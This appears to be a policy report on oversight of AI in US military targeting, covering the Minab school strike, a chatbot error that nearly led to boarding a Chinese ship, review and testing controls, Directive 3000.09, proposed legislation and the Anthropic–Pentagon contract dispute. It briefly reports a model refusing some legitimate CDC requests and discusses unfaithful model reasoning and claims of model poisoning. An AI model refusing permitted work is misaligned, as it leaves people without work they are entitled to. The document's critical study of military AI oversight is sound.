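These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Maven could have recommended the building because a database listed it as military, and a person could have approved it for the same reason. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. To find one, they would have needed to compare old satellite images with recent ones, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison.

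More time with the same file would therefore not have saved the school. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because staff who have to get through 1,000 targets in a day have less opportunity to order new analysis of any one of them. This is an inference that the published evidence neither confirms nor rules out.

Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation, according to Bloomberg reporting that Keating cites. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) says that Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks would help if the software compares each entry with current images or flags entries that nobody has updated for years. If it only rereads the database that contained the error, it will confirm the mistake.

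### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report wrongly warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, but the military caught the error in time. CNN's Lillis and Cohen disclosed the incident that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of what went wrong.

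An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified what was on board. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up as a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

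This account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The remark about war is an opinion about what China would have done, and boarding a merchant ship might have caused only a diplomatic crisis. Still, the sources agree that a chatbot's error nearly caused an armed operation against a Chinese vessel.

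Keating considers the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, though the public accounts don't describe what checks the analyst made. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources.

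The formatting was probably part of the problem. A polished report used to be a rough sign that someone had spent hours on it, so a commander could reasonably give it more weight than a hasty note. Now an analyst can produce an equally polished report in seconds, however weak the evidence.

People were in the loop at every stage. The analyst passed the error on, commanders acted on it, and other officials stopped the operation by going back to the original intelligence. It helped that ships are slow and that this was a single decision with obvious risks. Nobody could check each of 1,000 targets in a day that carefully. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no common standard for catching them.

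### Petrov and the case for human judgment

People who want a human in the loop often have Stanislav Petrov in mind. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov decided it was a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

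A machine programmed to report every alarm would have reported this one, so there is a real case for human judgment. But Petrov had advantages that many reviewers lack. He was an engineer who knew the system's faults, he could check the alarm against radar, and he had only one alarm to think about. He later said that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. If so, the outcome depended as much on who was on duty as on having a human make the judgment.

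He was also judging a kind of event that almost never happens. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. When an alarm came, the chance that it was real would be about

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

Petrov's scepticism suited his job, because an officer who disbelieved every alarm would be right 99 times in 100. A targeting officer who disbelieved every proposal on a list that is 90% correct would be wrong nine times in ten, so he needs some way to tell which tenth of the list to doubt.

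People sometimes get such decisions badly wrong without AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. The case is evidence against human judgment and should be weighed alongside Petrov's.

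In 2024 the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes that consensus but warns that AI elsewhere in the command system may give leaders false confidence in what they believe is happening. Petrov could see that the satellite and radar data conflicted. If software merged such data into a single picture with one confidence figure, an officer in his position might have much less reason to doubt it, even with the authority to do so.

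### Minimum review times

A minimum review time is the easiest remedy to enforce. If every target must get at least 15 minutes of review, 5 reviewers can approve no more than 240 in a 12-hour shift, and approving 1,000 would take 21 reviewers. This would rule out 20-second approvals. It would also force commanders to choose openly between approving fewer targets and adding reviewers, whereas now they can add targets by reducing the time spent on each.

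A fixed 15-minute minimum can't make reviewers use the time well. A reviewer with no new information may simply wait for it to pass. The minimum is also unworkable against incoming missiles, where the system must act quickly, and Talbert accepts that some safeguards must give way there. He would still deliberately slow the approval of planned and strategic strikes, in which a mistake is hard to reverse and a delay often does less harm.

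### Independent second sources

Talbert also recommends that one person find the target and another authorise the strike. He notes that US practice already works roughly this way, though small units may lack the staff for it. The second person adds more if they have different information from the first.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 errors on the day's list come from an outdated database that every reviewer uses, so no reviewer can catch them. The other 60 are visible to a careful reader, and each reviewer catches half of those that remain. One reviewer lets 40 + 30 = 70 errors through. A second reviewer who reads the same file reduces that to 40 + 15 = 55. If the single reviewer instead gets recent satellite images, which let the reviewer catch 32 of the 40 database errors, the total falls to 8 + 30 = 38. In this example, the new evidence removes 32 errors, about twice the 15 removed by a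 second reviewer.

Requiring fresh images also has drawbacks. Satellites and analysts are limited, clouds can block the view, and a mobile target may leave before the new image arrives. The requirement makes most sense for fixed buildings, which are the easiest to check and often the most likely to contain civilians.

A second AI system that shares the first one's database or underlying model doesn't count as a second source. At Minab, a recent photograph or the analyst's forgotten note would have been the useful second source, whether a person or a program looked for it.

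### Planted errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images so that supervisors can measure how many the screeners notice. A targeting staff could similarly insert false proposals into the day's list of targets. Supervisors could then tell whether reviewers were checking at all, which they can't tell from the approval record, and knowing that the list contains false proposals might keep reviewers alert.

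The estimates would be rough at first. If a supervisor plants 20 errors in a day and reviewers catch 10, the best estimate is that they catch 50% of errors, but the true figure could easily be from about 28% to 72%. After ten days, with 200 errors planted and 100 caught, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Obvious mistakes, such as a hospital labelled as a hospital, would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. To imitate the Minab error, the supervisor would have to plant a building whose file looks normal but whose recent images show a playground, and then see whether anyone asks for the images. Above all, the staff must ensure that no planted target reaches a pilot. A separate system would have to remove every planted target after review, and people could be killed if it failed.

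### Displayed uncertainty

A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. About nine in ten proposals marked 90% should be correct, and developers can test this when a system identifies vehicles in photographs. There may be no comparable record for testing a chatbot's conclusion about a ship's cargo or a forecast of enemy intentions, so people could mistake a guess for a measurement.

Even an accurate figure can do harm if the reviewer sees it too early. Talbert proposes hiding it until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment, because people tend to anchor on numbers. The reviewer could still see the reasons for doubt from the start, such as the age of the latest image, the number of separate sources and any conflicting evidence. For a building like the school, the date of the last update would probably have been more useful than a percentage.

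To counter the triage trap, Talbert wants military doctrine to require systems to show alternative targets and competing explanations, even if that slows them somewhat. A program that proposes striking a building as a barracks would also have to show the next most likely explanation, perhaps that the building is now a school. This is sensible for important strikes. But if the program added three alternatives to each of 1,000 proposals, reviewers with 3.6 minutes per proposal would probably stop reading the alternatives.

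He would also have the person who authorises a strike write one sentence on why this target meets the criteria now. He recognises that this could become a ritual. The person could also have the chatbot write the sentence, as happened with the report on the Chinese ship, and it would then be no evidence that the person had assessed the target.

### Training and feedback

Good training has to include the machine's failures. The Army had trained Patriot operators to trust their software, and they had little preparation for its errors. A crew that had spent a week dealing with false tracks in a simulator might at least have recognised that the software could be wrong. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a brief introduction to AI is not enough and might even be counterproductive. Pfaff's concern about fading skills is a reason to have reviewers regularly assess some targets without the program's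 help. Those assessments would also provide a baseline for measuring whether the program improves their decisions.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the AI's answer. He adds that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get those features.

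*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, but the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, so the rise doesn't show that AI was responsible. To separate the two possible causes, investigators would need to know which strikes relied on AI, what the reviewers saw before approving them, and who was at the target. Reviewers need much the same information to learn from experience, because they can't tell which approvals were mistakes if they never find out who was at the target.

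## Reviews, tests, records and law inside the state

An officer with 14 minutes for each target cannot discover that the program that produced the list fails in snow. Someone has to find such faults before the fighting starts, or trace them afterwards so that they don't recur. In the United States, the brigade's howitzer drones would be subject to eight such controls between the first design and a possible hearing in Congress.

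| Control | Who acts | What they go on | What they can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Design, intended use, test results | Purchase or use of an unlawful weapon |
| Testing | Test units and an independent office | Trials | Nothing directly, but a bad result can delay production |
| Senior approval | Three top officials, twice | The project's plans, tests and legal review | Development or fielding |
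| Rules of engagement | The president, the defence secretary and commanders | The mission and the enemy | Any use outside the rules |
| Logging | Engineers and operators | Sensor data, software output, approvals | Nothing by itself |
| Incident reporting | Whoever notices a failure | One failure or near miss | Further use, if a commander reacts |
| Investigation | Appointed officers, inspectors, prosecutors | Logs, images, interviews | A repeat of the failure |
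| Legislative oversight | Congress | Reports, briefings, hearings | Funding, and anything it bans |

### Legal review

States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must determine whether using each new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The US has not joined, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Its lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a military target.

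The howitzer drone would probably pass legal review. Lawyers judge a weapon in its expected use, and a drone that can tell howitzers from farm machinery in ordinary conditions is not indiscriminate by nature. The commander must judge whether a particular launch is lawful. The lawyers could forbid launches over snow, but only if they knew that the program fails there.

Military lawyers can interpret a treaty unaided, but they can't inspect a neural network. They would have to learn how the system behaves from test results, which often come from the developer. The developer knows which trials it left out and could lose a contract if the results are poor. A homeowner who can't check an electrician's work faces the same hidden-information problem.

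Software updates make the problem worse. If the developer retrains the model every month and a review takes three months, the brigade will already be flying April's version when the lawyers finish reviewing January's. The army could freeze the model, or agree in advance which changes need a new review. A new target type should clearly require one, and a longer battery life probably should too, because it lengthens the search.

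### Testing

After engineers check that a system meets its specification, soldiers try it in conditions similar to combat, a stage called operational testing. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee this stage, because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. A major program must complete operational testing before full production. The office reports the results to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, but it can't veto a weapon.

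Testing for rare errors takes a lot of trials. If a program has a false-match rate of *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent looks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough error-free looks to bring this down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3,000.

A computer can run 3,000 stored images through the program in an afternoon. Realistic trials with decoys, jamming, smoke and bad weather take much longer, but the program is most likely to fail in those conditions. After a substantial update, testers can't assume that the old results still hold.

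In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing office's staff from 94 to 46, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If trials fell in proportion, from 3,000 to 1,000, a test with no errors would show only that the error rate was below about 3 in 1,000. Trials may not fall as much as funding, since the services pay for many of their own tests, but the services that want the weapon would then control more of the evidence about it.

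A Senate proposal to create a command for robotic and autonomous systems could have a similar effect. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, the commander would be the main operational test authority for those systems. The same officer would help bring them into use and decide whether they were ready. Congress set up the 1983 office to prevent this sort of arrangement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants systems certified before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where they are likely to fail. This timing makes sense because a buyer has the most leverage before it signs. But certification would delay every system, including good ones, and a small drone maker might go out of business while waiting.

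### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, whose current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for senior approval, the control that applies specifically to autonomous weapons. The directive is often misunderstood. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that did not appear in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version is 24 pages, up from 15, and adds a flowchart and a working group to guide projects through the approval process, but Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits in it.

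The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve a system before formal development. The vice chairman, the policy under secretary and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must then approve it before operational use. Among other things, they must confirm that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that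 it will otherwise stop or ask for instructions, which means a drone with jammed communications would have to stop.

Several kinds of weapon don't need this approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects and not at people
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way
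- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some jammers

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out. The howitzer drones fit none of the exemptions, so they would need both approvals. Phalanx is exempt, and Patriot apparently is too, even though it has shot down friendly aircraft. The exemptions reflect how urgent and local a weapon's job is, and they are a rough guide to how much damage its mistakes could do.

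The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require manual control, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. A person can assess the surroundings and launch a weapon that then operates alone. The Pentagon can reasonably say that a ship's gun and a long-range drone need different kinds of judgment. But without a definition of "appropriate", officials who think a drone gets too little supervision have no standard to cite, and officials under pressure can approve it without violating one.

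### Waivers and urgent fielding

Any of the approving officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the legal review is still required. Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver in writing within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period.

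Armed forces do sometimes need weapons quickly. In November 2026 Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Drone defense is about the strongest case for haste, because the threat is already here and many of these weapons fire only at objects near a base. The case is weaker for a drone that hunts vehicles across a river, because its mistakes would happen far from anyone who could see them, and an urgent need in one battle could easily become a reason to keep an unreviewed weapon for years.

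The directive is also fragile because it is only a policy. Hegseth's monthly board can waive any requirement not in statute, which appears to include the directive's.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wrote that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Under a 2023 law, it must brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the briefing does not have to be public.

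### Why decision-support systems escape

Maven may find a building, rank it and suggest a bomb, but an analyst formally selects the building as a target. Because a person selected the target, the bomb is at most semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The directive does not apply to Maven, because Maven is not a weapon. An error in a database can therefore lead to a strike on the wrong target without involving any system that the three senior officials had to approve.

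Other controls still apply. Lawyers advise on strikes, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess every major AI system in operational use. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000, but a specialised targeting tool with 40 users would not, no matter how many strikes it influenced. The assessment method isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments aren't due until January 2028, almost two years after the start of the war with Iran.

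Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to decision support. They would have the Pentagon make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They would also require a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare", and logs that include the model's written reasoning.

Making one named person responsible for reviewing a target could prevent everyone from assuming that someone else had checked it. But the rule mainly determines who gets blamed unless that person has the time and evidence to review the target properly.

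Several senators have tried to close the gap by changing the definitions. The *HALO Act* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the directive uses "select and engage". The "or" might extend coverage to software that only identifies targets, though someone would still have to argue that Maven is part of a weapon system. The *SAM AI Bill* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) is clearer because it lists intelligence support to lethal targeting and decision support in time-sensitive operations among its high-consequence uses.

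### Controls in the field

Once the drones reach the brigade, rules of engagement govern when soldiers may use them. The president and the defence secretary approve standing rules, and commanders can add tighter ones for a mission. US rules commonly require "positive identification", a reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate target. People can apply that phrase as written, but a drone needs a numerical threshold. If the program reports 85% confidence that an object is a howitzer, somebody has to decide whether that is reasonable certainty, and that person may be an engineer who set the threshold a year earlier.

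Logs should make such choices visible. A useful record of a strike would include the sensor data, the model version, the threshold, the alternatives the program rejected, what appeared on the officer's screen and how long the officer looked at it. With the original inputs and the same version of the model, investigators can rerun the decision, then change one input, such as the date of a satellite image, to see whether the recommendation changes. For a language model they would need many reruns, because its answers vary from run to run.

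A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence because it may be a plausible story that doesn't match how the model reached its answer. This is why Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for "faithful" reasoning. A single-use drone's log is destroyed with the drone unless the drone transmits it first. In heavy jamming, the brigade may recover only the settings it loaded before launch.

Incident reports matter most for errors that do no serious harm, because these are easily missed. The false report about a Chinese ship injured nobody, and without the leak to CNN, other commands might never have learned from it. Civil aviation offers a model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and in return the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. An analyst who passed on a chatbot's error would be more likely to admit it on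 similar terms. The armed forces would also have to record how often people use each system, because ten failures in 100 uses are much more worrying than ten in 100,000.

After a serious failure, a commander usually appoints an officer to investigate, and inspectors general or military prosecutors may also investigate. Investigators can demand records and question witnesses, but they often belong to the organisation they are investigating. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check, as with the unpublished findings on Minab.

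### The Senate framework

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put the first detailed rules for military AI into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The rules largely follow a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

The Arms Control Association's account lists what the systems would need:

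- supervision by human operators, who get enough data to monitor the system
- a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the bill would bar the military from using AI to track or profile people in the United States.

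Codification might be the most valuable part, because Hegseth's board could not waive a statute. The framework could also cover decision support. The text from Senator Coons's office (2026) requires review of autonomous weapons "and supporting artificial intelligence capabilities", and seems to apply the human-judgment rule to any AI capability the department uses unless it is exempt. If the final wording is similar, it would be hard to exclude Maven.

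The requirement for supervision is harder to apply, because no operator could supervise the brigade's howitzer drones with radio links jammed. A strict reading of the framework would ban them, though under a looser one a 20-minute timer might count as a means of termination. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), parts of which the committee adopted, shows how loose such wording can be. It refers to guaranteeing human responsibility "when appropriate given system design", so a developer could weaken the guarantee by designing a drone without a radio.

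"Target selection logic" is ambiguous too. For older software it could mean a list of rules, but for a neural network it could mean billions of parameters that an investigator couldn't interpret. A requirement to preserve everything needed for a rerun would be clearer and easier to enforce. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft also doesn't mention the directive's existing waivers, so it is uncertain whether they would still apply.

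### What became of the bill

The House took a lighter approach. Its Armed Services Committee approved a version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and terminates each use of force. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had not gone beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

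The Senate framework was still not law on 8 December, the date of a House print of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The print provides for a joint explanatory statement, which suggests that it is the text the two chambers negotiated. Its part on research and testing covers the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports, a repository of test data, regional test hubs, and an alternative testing route for some programs. None of these is the incident repository or the rule on human judgment. But the Senate had put its framework outside the testing part of its own bill, so it is unclear whether the negotiators kept it.

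### A law on nuclear launch

The framework includes a ban on using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. The Senate text is a prohibition, whereas the defence act for fiscal 2025 only states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

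The ban would require little change from the armed forces, since US policy already reserves this decision for people. It would mainly stop a future administration from quietly changing that policy. But it covers only the final decision, so software could still shape the warning and recommend a response. Gillibrand's bill would also ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left out that provision.

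### Britain and Sweden

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so its weapons reviews are a legal duty. Military lawyers carry them out. The Ministry of Defence has described the process but does not publish individual reviews. The ministry's 2024 rules on "dependable" AI cover AI across defence, not only in weapons, so they would apply to a British counterpart of Maven even if it were not classed as a weapon. Each major defence organisation must also appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

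Britain's controls are looser in other ways. It has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined a House of Lords committee's 2023 request for one. Parliament also has no annual defence policy bill in which to demand notice of waivers. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) criticises the secrecy, the weak safeguards and the reliance on private contractors. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Britain's dependence on American technology makes testing harder, because a British reviewer may have to rely on what a foreign supplier chooses to disclose.

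Sweden has had a standing delegation to review new weapons since 1974. Its members have included medical and technical experts as well as lawyers and officers, so it relies less on the developer to explain what a weapon does. If a weapon fails the review, the delegation can urge the authority to change the design, consider an alternative or limit how soldiers use it. This works well for a howitzer drone that fails in snow, which should probably be restricted rather than banned. A panel that reviews finished designs would still struggle with software that changes every month.

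### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of new rules argue that the law of war already covers AI. Commanders must direct attacks only at military targets, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply to every weapon, so they don't go out of date. A drone can't be prosecuted, so people remain responsible. Commanders are also responsible for their subordinates. In 1946 the US executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. Commanders are now generally liable if they knew or should have known about such crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them.

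This is a strong argument about conventional weapons and fairly simple software. For an opaque system, it depends on what the commander could have known. Suppose a drone built to attack howitzers mistakes a snow-covered harvester for one and kills a farmer. If the commander had ignored a test report that warned about snow, prosecutors would have a case. If the drone had done well in thorough winter trials, the death would probably be an honest mistake, which is not a war crime. If nobody had tested the drone in snow, the case would be hard to decide.

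Command responsibility fits that case poorly, because the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime. The drone has no intentions and so can't commit one. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander over the decision to launch, and for most war crimes they would have to prove intent or at least recklessness.

Courts also judge commanders on the information they had at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wantonly devastating northern Norway. He had believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the tribunal held that his honest judgment was enough even though it proved wrong. This standard is fair to a commander in a confused retreat, but it could reward ignorance if applied to the use of a targeting program, because a commander who never asks about error rates has fewer warnings to account for.

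Defenders of existing law can answer that a commander should know how a weapon performed in tests, and that launching it without asking is itself a failure to take precautions. That seems right, but a court could apply this standard only if the weapon was tested and the court could see the results. The state may also be liable for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty, though foreign civilians rarely find a court that will hear their claims.

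Existing law is therefore adequate as a standard of conduct, but it depends on test results and logs that it does little to produce. This makes the cuts to the testing office a particular problem for anyone who thinks existing law is enough.

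## Limits set by the companies that supply the models

The company that trained a model usually knows more than military reviewers do about how the model fails, and the company can decline to sell it for uses it considers unsafe. Suppose a company supplies a language model to the brigade's headquarters but doesn't want the model to direct the howitzer drones without a person's approval. The company could write a ban into the contract or attach a usage policy that lists what customers may and may not do. It could also train the model to refuse the task, change the model's behaviour in the next version, or stop supplying it.

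On an ordinary commercial service, these methods support one another. The company can scan requests as they arrive, notice that a customer is assigning targets to drones, and close the account. But it might not see any of the requests made on a classified network.

### What a supplier can see and enforce

The best public evidence comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers. A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the requests, and the tool can't block anything. Once a model is installed, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To update it, the company has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon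 test before use. This account comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government offered no evidence against it.

A usage policy on such a network is therefore only a promise by the customer. The supplier might learn of a breach from a leak or a contractor, probably long after it happened. Refusals trained into the model still work there, but they also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The supplier can influence the customer's future use to some extent by releasing new versions or threatening to withdraw the model, but it has almost no influence over immediate uses such as a strike planned for the same day.

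### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

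That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

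Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, later cited two incidents as reasons for distrust. He said Anthropic's leaders proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to a ban. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports in the court file linked the second incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

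On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that the US military reportedly used Claude in starting its operations in Iran less than 24 hours after Hegseth's announcement.

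On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." This suggests the two sides could have agreed on the contract itself.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case under one of them in California, ruled for the company on 27 August. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI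 model.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. It applied a broader law from 2018, which the majority read as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority reasoned that the Pentagon can't rely forever on models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms.

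The courts interpreted different definitions, so both could be right about the statutes. They disagree more directly about motive. Lin found retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

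### What other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. In mid-2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and by June 2026 it was testing the other three companies' models as replacements for Anthropic's on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Suppliers that sign new contracts presumably accept the "any lawful use" wording that Hegseth's January strategy requires.

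OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, but the details are less clear. The agreement reportedly includes a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was describing a rival on the day he lost the Pentagon's business. The exact wording matters because a clause that forbids only unlawful autonomous weapons adds nothing to the law, and one that forbids whatever Pentagon policy forbids would weaken if the Pentagon loosened Directive 3000.09.

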